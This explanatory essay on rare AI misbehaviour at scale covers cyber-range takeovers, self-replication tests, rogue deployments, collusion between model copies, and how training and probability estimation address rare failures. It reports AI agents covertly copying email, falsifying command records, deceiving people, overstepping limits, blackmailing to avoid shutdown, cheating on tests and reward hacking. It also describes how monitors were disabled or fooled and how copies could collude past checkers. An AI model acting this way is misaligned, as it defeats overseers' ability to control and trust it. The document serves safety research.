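Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that AI systems had so far escaped control only in cyberspace but could easily do so in financial markets. Agents are gaining the access they would need to do this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than 1,000 public connectors that link AI systems to financial tools, and found that the share of new connectors that let agents carry out transactions as well as read data grew between December 2024 and July 2025.

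A single agent can also misbehave without obvious pressure from other agents. Hindustan Times describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After a context reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection.

### Breaking into a network alone

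An agent without access to a vital system would have to break into one. AISI measures this skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed 22 steps on average.

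AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the agent started with a foothold inside.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced in December that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

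The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents received only the goal and worked out for themselves how to attack services they had no ready-made method for attacking.

But Zero Energy was easier than a real company in several ways:

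- The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first.
- AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.
- OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

The network was also unusual in having no cloud services. On the other hand, it lacked the old, badly maintained systems that real networks often contain. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He cautions that the test does not prove they could evade a capable security team.

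An outside test points to the same weakness. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but not in fully hardened targets. Astra scored 100 per cent on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85 per cent for Sol, but its score on evading detection was 52 per cent, barely above Sol's 51.

A lone run can therefore probably take over some company networks. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to take over a system that many lives depend on, or a great many systems before anyone responded.

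### Expert knowledge without hands

In biology, models contain far more knowledge than an agent could use by itself. AISI found that by 2025 models outperformed experts with doctorates by up to 60 per cent on open-ended biology questions and by up to 90 per cent at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a study of people without a scientific background, the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet.

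All of these results concern advice or written plans. In 2025, models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, though newer models are probably better at this. Even with better models, somebody has to handle the materials, so an agent acting alone would have to deceive a laboratory, hire a person or gain control of automated equipment. It might not need another AI agent, but it would need people or machines that could block the work, make mistakes or raise the alarm.

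For now, the greater danger in biology is probably a person who deliberately uses a model to help cause harm. One successful misuse would be enough, but this is a different failure from an agent deviating from its operator's wishes.

### Starting further copies

Time is one of the main limits on a lone run, and a run that copied itself could overcome it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, one run working around the clock would take over about 11 networks like Zero Energy a week, and a hundred copies would take over about 1,100. These figures exclude the work of getting into each network to begin with.

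An agent can copy itself in two ways. It can start more instances through its developer's service, perhaps with a stolen key. This takes little skill, but the developer can cut off all the copies at once, and someone has to pay for them. At $168 a run, $10,000 covers about 60 runs. The agent can also copy its weights to outside computers, where the developer cannot switch the copies off.

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks, divides the second route into four skills: obtaining money and computing power, stealing the weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 task groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. AISI still thought real self-replication was unlikely to work, because the tasks were simplified and the models were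 weakest at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

An agent that is fairly likely to succeed at each step can still be unlikely to complete the whole chain. If it succeeded at each of the four steps 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. If it succeeded at each of the first two 80 per cent of the time and each of the last two 20 per cent of the time, the figure would fall to under 3 per cent. An agent that can retry failed steps will do better, but each retry gives defenders another chance to notice.

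By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. The tests measure whether a model can replicate itself when told to, not whether it would try unprompted in a rare run.

### The race against detection

An agent that depends on the operator's computers can be stopped by the operator if somebody notices. The best independent assessment of this is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. METR investigated whether agents could set up a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them.

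METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The agents were good at engineering when progress was easy to check, but weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

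To test the monitoring, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to reason in text to solve hard problems, so METR thinks they would find it very hard to defeat monitors that read that text.

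The Hugging Face attack came two months later. Nobody at OpenAI was investigating while the agents were at work, so the attack does not contradict METR's conclusion, but it shows how late an investigation can start. The agents were also learning to falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had developed a way to run one command while the record showed another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained such falsifications, all of them small.

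Suppose defenders have a 10 per cent chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, then has about a 1 per cent chance of finishing. The chance rises to about 20 per cent at GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours. An event as fast as Knight's would finish 92 per cent of the time. A faster model can therefore be much more dangerous even if it is no better at hiding.

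Copying the agent speeds up the attack but may do little to change the odds in this race. If ten copies split the 15.4 hours of work and each runs the same hourly risk as a single agent of exposing the whole attack, they finish in about an hour and a half with the same 20 per cent chance. Copies help the attack more if defenders are slow to respond. A team that needs six hours to respond could stop the single agent but not the ten copies.

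### When one deviant is not enough

If a catastrophe requires several deviant agents, the number needed matters enormously. Let λ = np be the expected number of deviants in n independent runs with a per-run rate of p. When p is small, the chance of at least k deviants is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

The table uses a misbehaviour rate of one in a million runs. The last column covers the earlier example of a model version with a 1 per cent chance of having a flaw that causes misbehaviour once in 10,000 runs, which gives the same average rate.

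| Deviants needed | 1 million independent runs | 10 million independent runs | 1 million runs, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 99.95% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 99.7% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 97% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | 54% | 1% |

If an average of one run in a million is deviant, ten deviants in a million independent runs are almost impossible. A flaw shared across the runs makes that outcome about 90,000 times as likely. Even without a shared flaw, ten million runs would produce ten deviants on average.

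If harm required several independent deviants to act at the same time, they would still have to coincide by chance. Suppose the ten million runs are spread evenly over 1,000 hours and each lasts less than an hour. The chance that two deviants run in the same hour is about 5 per cent, and the chance that ten do is practically zero. Independent deviants are therefore a serious concern mainly where their effects last, for example when each leaves a hidden weakness in the same software.

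A group of deviant agents need not arise by coincidence if one deviant can recruit others. If a single deviant could recruit nine others half the time, the chance of getting ten deviants in a million runs would rise from one in nine million to 39 per cent. A common trigger can also produce a group without any recruitment. If a thousand agents read the same misleading web page and each has a 2 per cent chance of responding badly, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least ten will.

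### Could copies act together without communicating?

In his essay *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several possibilities. One AI agent might be able to take power alone, or several might do so by coordinating. Several might also seek power at about the same time without coordinating, and together leave people unable to resist. Copies of one model might be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the others would do by asking what it would do itself.

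The last possibility requires only that the agents have similar dispositions and opportunities, so it is more worrying for copies of one model than for a mixture of models.

To act together deliberately, the copies would also need to choose the same moment or method. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people do this without talking, by choosing whatever option stands out. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York without an arranged place, many chose Grand Central Station. Copies of a model may be better at this than strangers, because the same option will tend to stand out to all of them. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game, some groups of copies drifted towards a letter that their model favoured.

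Enough copies could act together even if some chose different moments. Suppose twenty copies are willing to misbehave, ten must act together, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the most obvious moment. At least ten would choose it about 87 per cent of the time.

But this example assumes that twenty copies are already willing, which is in doubt when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a copy deviates because of a series of random draws that occurs once in a million runs. If it reasons that the other copies will do the same, it will be wrong about almost all of them, because their draws were different even though their weights are identical. The reasoning is sound only if the deviation came from something the copies share, such as a flaw in training, a faulty update or an impossible task that they have all received.

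A more practical form of the problem arises when one copy checks another's work. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, considers a model that might try to slip sabotaged code past a checker that is another copy of itself. The two would not need a signal, because the checker could pass all the sabotaged code it recognised. The researchers propose mixing in code that is known to be sabotaged, which would expose a checker that passes everything. To collude without being caught, the checker would have to tell its copy's sabotage from the planted samples, so both copies would need to choose the same hidden mark without discussing it.

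Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people assume too readily that advanced AI systems will collude. Designers can use different systems, give them opposing roles, and limit what they remember and what they can say to each other. These measures are most convincing when the systems really are different. Separate roles and contexts may help with copies of one model, but the copies still share the same weights.

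There is little direct evidence on this dispute. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious action to gain long-term power. To coordinate silently, a group of agents would need both the desire and the ability, and the clearest case of mass misbehaviour so far relied on tens of thousands of messages.

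### Capabilities that would change the answer

On present evidence, a lone run could do a company enormous damage, but it could probably cause a catastrophe only if someone had already given it control over something catastrophic. A self-copying run would be more dangerous, but the published tests do not show that a model can establish itself on outside computers and stay there. Four developments would make a catastrophe caused by one agent more plausible:

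- Evasion. A model that scored as well on staying hidden as on breaking in would remove the main weakness that METR and Irregular found. AISI could test this by adding human or AI defenders to its ranges.
- Survival outside the developer's control. The steps to watch are installing the model on new machines and keeping it running for weeks while people try to remove it.
- Physical reach. Laboratories that carry out an agent's orders without human review would turn knowledge of biology into the ability to act on it.
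- Long-term planning. An agent would have to pursue a plan through setbacks and against opponents who adapt, which is harder than solving a fixed exercise.

Publicly available weights could supply part of the second capability even if agents became no more skilled. Haigh estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the leading models, according to Help Net Security. He expects them to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. An agent built on such a model would not need to steal its weights. The developer could not switch off the copies, but the owners of the computers running them still could.

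## Does training that lowers average misbehaviour remove the rare cases?

A catastrophe starts with a model that sometimes misbehaves, whether one deviant agent is enough to cause it or ten are needed. Developers can train a model to misbehave less often, and some researchers think such training leaves little to worry about.

### The optimists' case

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made this argument in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, in which they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes much of the essay to dispute it. Pope and Belrose compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, yet most children grow up reasonably considerate. AI developers can read and change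 every weight, and can reset a model after each experiment and try again under identical conditions.

The essay also argues that training leaves little room for hidden motives. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Pope and Belrose write that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely". The planning would use parts of the network that could be doing useful work, so training would repurpose them.

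Byrnes objects that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Belrose replied under his post that her argument applies to any AI whose internals developers adjust directly. Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, argues that an agent with a hidden aim might score well in training because it understands that high scores serve that aim. Training would then make the agent better at scoring without pushing its aim to change.

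Much of the dispute is therefore about generalisation, or whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. In a forum comment, Belrose writes that developers can clearly steer behaviour in training, and that current evidence strongly suggests language models generalise well beyond it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a later essay from the optimists' blog, supports this with two experiments. In one, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong on almost all the other problems, yet such networks learn to solve new ones.

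In the other experiment, researchers looked for networks that fitted their training data but failed on new data. They found many, often very similar to the networks that ordinary training produces. On a task where guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, the bad networks were right less than 53 per cent of the time, while ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent. Ordinary training therefore seldom produces networks that generalise badly, even though they are easy to build on purpose.

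### Why training barely registers rare behaviour

An accuracy of 98.5 per cent still leaves 15 errors in 1,000. The optimists argue in their later essay that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are "likely to encounter". A one-in-a-million situation is unlikely in any single run but almost certain to occur in a large deployment.

Training reduces an average, so each kind of misbehaviour counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose one kind occurs with probability p and carries a penalty c. It then contributes pc to the average penalty. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a score inside the model that training can raise or lower. The average penalty changes with z at the rate

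c × p × (1 − p).

This is 0.09c for a behaviour that occurs in 10 per cent of runs and about 0.000001c for one that occurs once in a million runs, so the pressure to change the common behaviour is about 90,000 times as strong.

Training estimates the average from the runs that happen. If the rare behaviour occurs once in a million runs, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 training runs will contain no example. The penalty for the behaviour would then never apply, so a developer could make it 90,000 times larger without any effect. If the rate stays the same after release, a hundred million runs will contain about a hundred examples.

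Some behaviour cannot appear in ordinary training. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. More training runs in 2026 would not reveal this unless somebody changed the date. Hilton is mainly concerned that a change in the mix of inputs can make a rare failure much more common.

### Do rare failures share causes with common ones?

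The calculation above assumes that each kind of misbehaviour has its own score z, which training adjusts separately. In a real network, many behaviours depend on the same weights. If training teaches an agent to ask before it deletes a customer's records, the agent may also become more careful with backups and email accounts, even if neither came up in training. Penalising common misbehaviour could suppress rare forms that training never sampled.

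How much this helps depends on how many separate causes the misbehaviour has. Suppose a model has 1,000 kinds of misbehaviour, each occurring once in a million runs, so that about one run in 1,000 goes wrong. The developer runs the model 100,000 times during training and completely fixes the cause of every failure that appears.

| Causes behind the 1,000 kinds | Causes that training is expected to reveal | Rate of misbehaviour afterwards |
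|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate causes | About 95 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 causes, 100 kinds each | Almost certainly all 10 | Almost certainly 0 |
| 1 common cause | Almost certainly 1 | Almost certainly 0 |

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes the case in the first row, where fixing one rare problem leaves the others in place, so repeated correction never brings the failure rate close to zero. The optimists expect results closer to those in the other rows. The red-teaming studies cited by Schwarzer and Niekum, in which testers try to make a model fail, suggest that harmful prompts fall into several distinct clusters. This gives more reason for hope than a thousand separate causes would, but a developer could still miss a small cluster.

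*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most systematic recent evidence. AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models, including deception, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on three to five safety tests and tried again. Each score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the training had closed. For example, raising honest answers from 60 to 90 per cent would close 75 per cent of the gap.

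For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke misbehaviour. In a separate trial, about 2,400 training examples brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on these ten problems. That few examples could hardly have covered every situation, so the training must have changed something more general.

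However, when the agents worked on only one safety test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A model apparently has to be trained against several forms of misbehaviour before it learns to avoid new ones, and developers are least likely to have varied examples of the rarest failures. The results are also average scores. If training removed 99 per cent of the misbehaviour from a model that misbehaved in 40 per cent of cases, the model would still misbehave in 0.4 per cent of them, or 4,000 times in a million.

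Chen and colleagues also caught some of the automated researchers cheating, for instance by secretly using data from the tests. They excluded these cases, which made up 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain errors that neither people nor AI agents detect, leaving developers confident in a model that is not safe. This danger is greatest where no reliable test exists, and nobody has a direct test for one-in-a-million failures.

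Released models can also misbehave often in some circumstances even after training has nearly eliminated misbehaviour in others. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from inside Anthropic, reports that fairly simple additions to the training data reduced "agentic misalignment" to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The term covers agents that turn against their operators, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Yet a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of attempts at the simulated hacking exercise described earlier.

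In Apollo's research task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data about 200 times less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but at Astra's rate a million runs would still include about 1,700 falsifications. Safety training may not explain the whole drop, since the two models differ in other ways and Astra often mentioned being in a test.

Optimists can also cite *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which observes that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. This is good evidence that murderous dispositions are uncommon, but much weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour in general, because people read only a small part of what agents do and may not recognise a failure when they see one.

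Optimists also claim that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only a little when their inputs change a little, which would make sudden switches to bad behaviour unlikely. Such a tendency makes these switches rarer but does not rule them out. Angell and colleagues say that advances in alignment have made harmful answers much less likely, but they still expect rare ones at the scale at which people now use these models.

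*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have so far behaved better on several measures, but considers them far from reliable enough for high-stakes work. It calls for more research on monitoring and aligning very large numbers of agents.

### Training on the worst cases

Several methods are meant to give rare failures more weight. In the simplest, a developer reduces the average penalty over the worst 1 per cent of runs, called the conditional value at risk, instead of the average over all runs. A one-in-a-million failure then counts a hundred times as much. But the worst 1 per cent includes only runs that happened during training, so the failure still has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100,000 runs.

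In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model on what they find. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this on a filter meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They paid contractors to find injuries the filter missed, then trained it on those examples.

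Training roughly doubled the time the contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a special search tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The filter worked as well as before on ordinary text. But after training, a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. Making failures harder to find helps against an attacker with limited time, but it does not remove the failures.

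This kind of training searches only the inputs that developers think of. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists three ways it can fall short. Ordinary users may stumble on inputs that nobody tried, attackers may search harder than the developer did, and a capable model may deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is in training. The last is especially difficult to address, because a longer search won't help if the model recognises every artificial input.

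AI agents have since taken over much of the search for misbehaviour. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment now comes from an auditing agent that places the model in a difficult scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A second model then judges the result. Chen and colleagues used such audits to guide training. Their automated researchers worked for a week on two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, and improved them on all ten problems together.

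These audits search over whole conversations and simulated situations, and can try far more of them than human contractors could. They can still miss anything the auditing agent does not set up or the judge does not recognise. If the auditor, judge and target are closely related models, they may also share blind spots.

Latent adversarial training searches inside the model instead. As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a new list of numbers. The developer looks for small changes to these numbers that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well despite them. The developer doesn't have to find a text that would produce the same internal state. In Hilton's example, the developer might be able to produce the state that means "it is 2032" without knowing that the date is the trigger.

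*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) credits the idea to earlier posts by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn. The search may not reach the dangerous state if the developer allows only small changes to the model's internal activations, but allowing large ones may concentrate training on states that no real text could produce. The method also needs a way to recognise misbehaviour, so it can address an unknown trigger more easily than an unknown kind of harm.

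### When training makes a rare behaviour common

Training can also increase misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the agent happens to find a cheat that the grader scores as a success, training will make that cheat more likely.

Rewards make a rare behaviour common much faster than penalties make it rarer. Suppose an agent uses a certain cheat in one run in 1,000. Each time the cheat appears, training doubles its odds if the grader rewards it and halves them if the grader penalises it.

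| After the cheat has appeared ten times | Rate | Expected training runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each appearance rewarded | About 50% | About 2,000 |
| Each appearance penalised | About 1 in a million | About 1 million |

Rewarding a behaviour makes it occur again sooner, and penalising it delays the next occurrence. Real training steps vary in size and affect many behaviours at once, but this feedback is present whenever a model is trained on its own attempts.

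Whether a rare cheat appears during training also depends on luck. A one-in-a-million cheat has about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in 100,000 training runs. If it does not turn up, training leaves it rare, but if it turns up early and the grader rewards it, the model may use it often in later runs. Two training attempts with the same settings could therefore produce models that cheat at very different rates.

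Better models may find ways to cheat that earlier ones could not. Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's post, argues that training will favour tricking human graders only once a model can do it well, so the problem could appear suddenly as models improve. A model might also learn to pursue the reward signal itself, such as a press of the thumbs-up button, if the press always coincided with a satisfied user during training.

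*Alignment is not solved* lists several early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning that behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often exploited flaws in programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. The essay doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, but OpenAI says in its account of the Hugging Face attack that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles and for communicating without permission.

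Measured alignment improved greatly during 2025 while companies were increasing their use of reinforcement learning, so the harm is not inevitable. Developers can catch some of it early by reviewing failures and also checking high-scoring runs for unusual methods. In the example, a one-in-a-million cheat would take about two million runs to reach a rate of 50 per cent, and about half of those runs would come after the cheat first appeared. A developer who spotted that first success and corrected the grader could stop the cheat while it was still extremely rare.

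## Can a model's internals show failures too rare to sample?

A model's weights determine the probability of every output it could give to every possible input. Behaviour that occurs once in a billion runs is therefore already in the weights, even if no test or training run has produced it. Someone with access to the weights could in principle discover it without waiting for it to happen.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can try them all to find the ones that lead to a rare failure. An inspector who finds one still has to estimate how often it will turn up, which depends on users, web pages and tools as well as on the model. For example, an operator may know that an agent wipes a disk after reading a certain sentence, but not whether customers will send that sentence every day or never.

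### Estimating the chance of an output nobody has seen

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a task with known answers, which they call low-probability estimation. A method receives a model, a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a target output, and must estimate how often the model produces that output, using too few runs to expect to see it even once. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the inputs.

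The researchers used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input of 21 to 34 tokens, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code that ended in a colon, and Spanish words. A program drew each token independently, so most of the inputs were gibberish. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to get the true frequencies. They then picked 256 next tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 model runs.

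They tried two approaches. The first was importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues applied to outputs. Here it favours inputs that make the target token more likely. One version adjusts the odds of tokens at each position separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from it instead of searching for inputs. The simpler of its two versions fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token. The better version splits the internal state just before the final output into two parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion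 combinations, some of which may produce the target token although none of the real inputs did. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

Both versions of importance sampling beat both versions of activation extrapolation on average. Adjusting positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same well-chosen guess for every token.

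Wu and Hilton were still interested in the losing approach, because importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the event. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but if we treat the codes as random, we can estimate that a random input will give it about once in 2^256 tries. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also a form of adversarial training, so it too depends on finding bad inputs.

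Two years later, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Wu and Hilton had used the true frequencies to adjust each method's estimates, partly because many estimates were zero, but nobody knows the true frequencies in real use. Parulekar and Liu dropped the adjustment and used a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens.

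The paper's own method approaches the rare event in steps, like the stepwise methods described earlier, but works on internal states instead of texts. It draws its first internal states from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for first on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that recombines two parts did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer. The new method sometimes gave far too low an estimate because the fitted distribution did not match the tail of the true one.

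All of these results concern a single token, which a developer could block. An agent's failure may take thousands of tokens and depend on what a website returns, so many paths can lead to it, and the weights determine only part of each path. For longer texts, methods that use a model's outputs still work better than those that use its internals. Dorman and colleagues used 8 million generated texts to study properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes devoting more of the samples to half-written replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

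### Reasoning from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure, using less computation than sampling needs. It calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument works through the network's calculations as a proof would, but treats two quantities as independent when no connection between them has been found. The estimate is revised if a connection is found later.

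Suppose an agent misuses a password only when two internal features are active together. One is active when the task seems impossible, and the other when a password is in view. If each is active on one input in 1,000 and they are independent, both are active on one in a million. A sample of 100,000 inputs would be enough to estimate each feature's rate to within about 10 per cent, and the product to within about 14 per cent. Counting actual misuse would take about 50 million inputs to reach the same precision.

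The features may not be independent, however. If each is active with probability p and their correlation is ρ, the chance that both are active is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation | Chance that both are active | Expected cases in 10,000 tests | Expected cases in 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | Practically 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 0.11 | 1,100 |
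| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

Even a very weak correlation of 0.01 makes the harm 11 times as likely. A tester who ran 10,000 inputs would have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the two features active together, and so would have little sign that the estimate was wrong.

The correlation could come from the network, for example if both features depend on the same earlier one, and inspection could reveal this. It could also come from the inputs the agent receives. Customers who give an agent a hopelessly broken system may also tend to leave passwords in its files. The weights do not determine how often that happens, so even a perfect reading of them would have to be combined with records of how people use the agent.

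The reduction in samples grows when more conditions have to coincide. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Its probability is one in 10^18, so observing it directly would take roughly 10^18 samples, while about three million would be enough to estimate its probability from the three separate rates.

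The Alignment Research Center conjectures that something similar is possible for every network, though nobody has proved it. Its "matching sampling principle" holds that each network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's list of weights, that a program could use to estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. The researchers hope that such a program would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The explanation could be as unreadable to people as the weights, since only the program has to use it. Finding it might take as much computation as training the network, which the organisation considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

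An estimate can be badly wrong if it misses a single connection between parts of a network. In another of the Alignment Research Center's examples, one layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match. They always do, but a method that analyses each layer separately and cannot make sense of the function will treat the answers as two coin tosses and predict a match half the time. This kind of error can also make harm look rarer than it is. If an agent does harm only after ten checks come out positive, and all ten are the same check with a 50 per cent chance of being positive, assuming independence puts the probability of harm at one in 1,024 instead of one in two.

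The best results so far are for networks that have never been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, the simplest common type of neural network, with random weights and random inputs. Its method uses the weights to calculate how the numbers in each layer are distributed, without running any inputs through the network. It starts with the numbers' averages and how strongly they vary together, and adds more complicated relationships if more accuracy is needed.

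For networks with 256 units per layer, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. One test allowed about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, so sampling would be almost useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. The method's typical error was below 30 per cent for events that occur about once in 570,000 inputs, and it still beat the alternatives down to nearly one in 57 million.

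Estimates calculated from the weights could eventually change how developers train models. Ordinary training cannot penalise a failure that never comes up, but training that used such an estimate could apply a penalty at every step. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method is reliable only for random networks and training makes a network less random.

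To be useful for agents, the method would have to work on trained networks and real text, and neither problem has been solved. The public contest in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* also uses random networks. The method would also need a dependable definition of harm. The Alignment Research Center imagines another AI system that judges each output, but a more capable model might fool it. If the estimates are inaccurate, training might lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

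### Can anyone prove that a bad output is impossible?

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output obeys a given rule for every input in a given set, instead of estimating how often it breaks the rule. In principle, such a proof would rule out even one-in-a-billion failures within that set.

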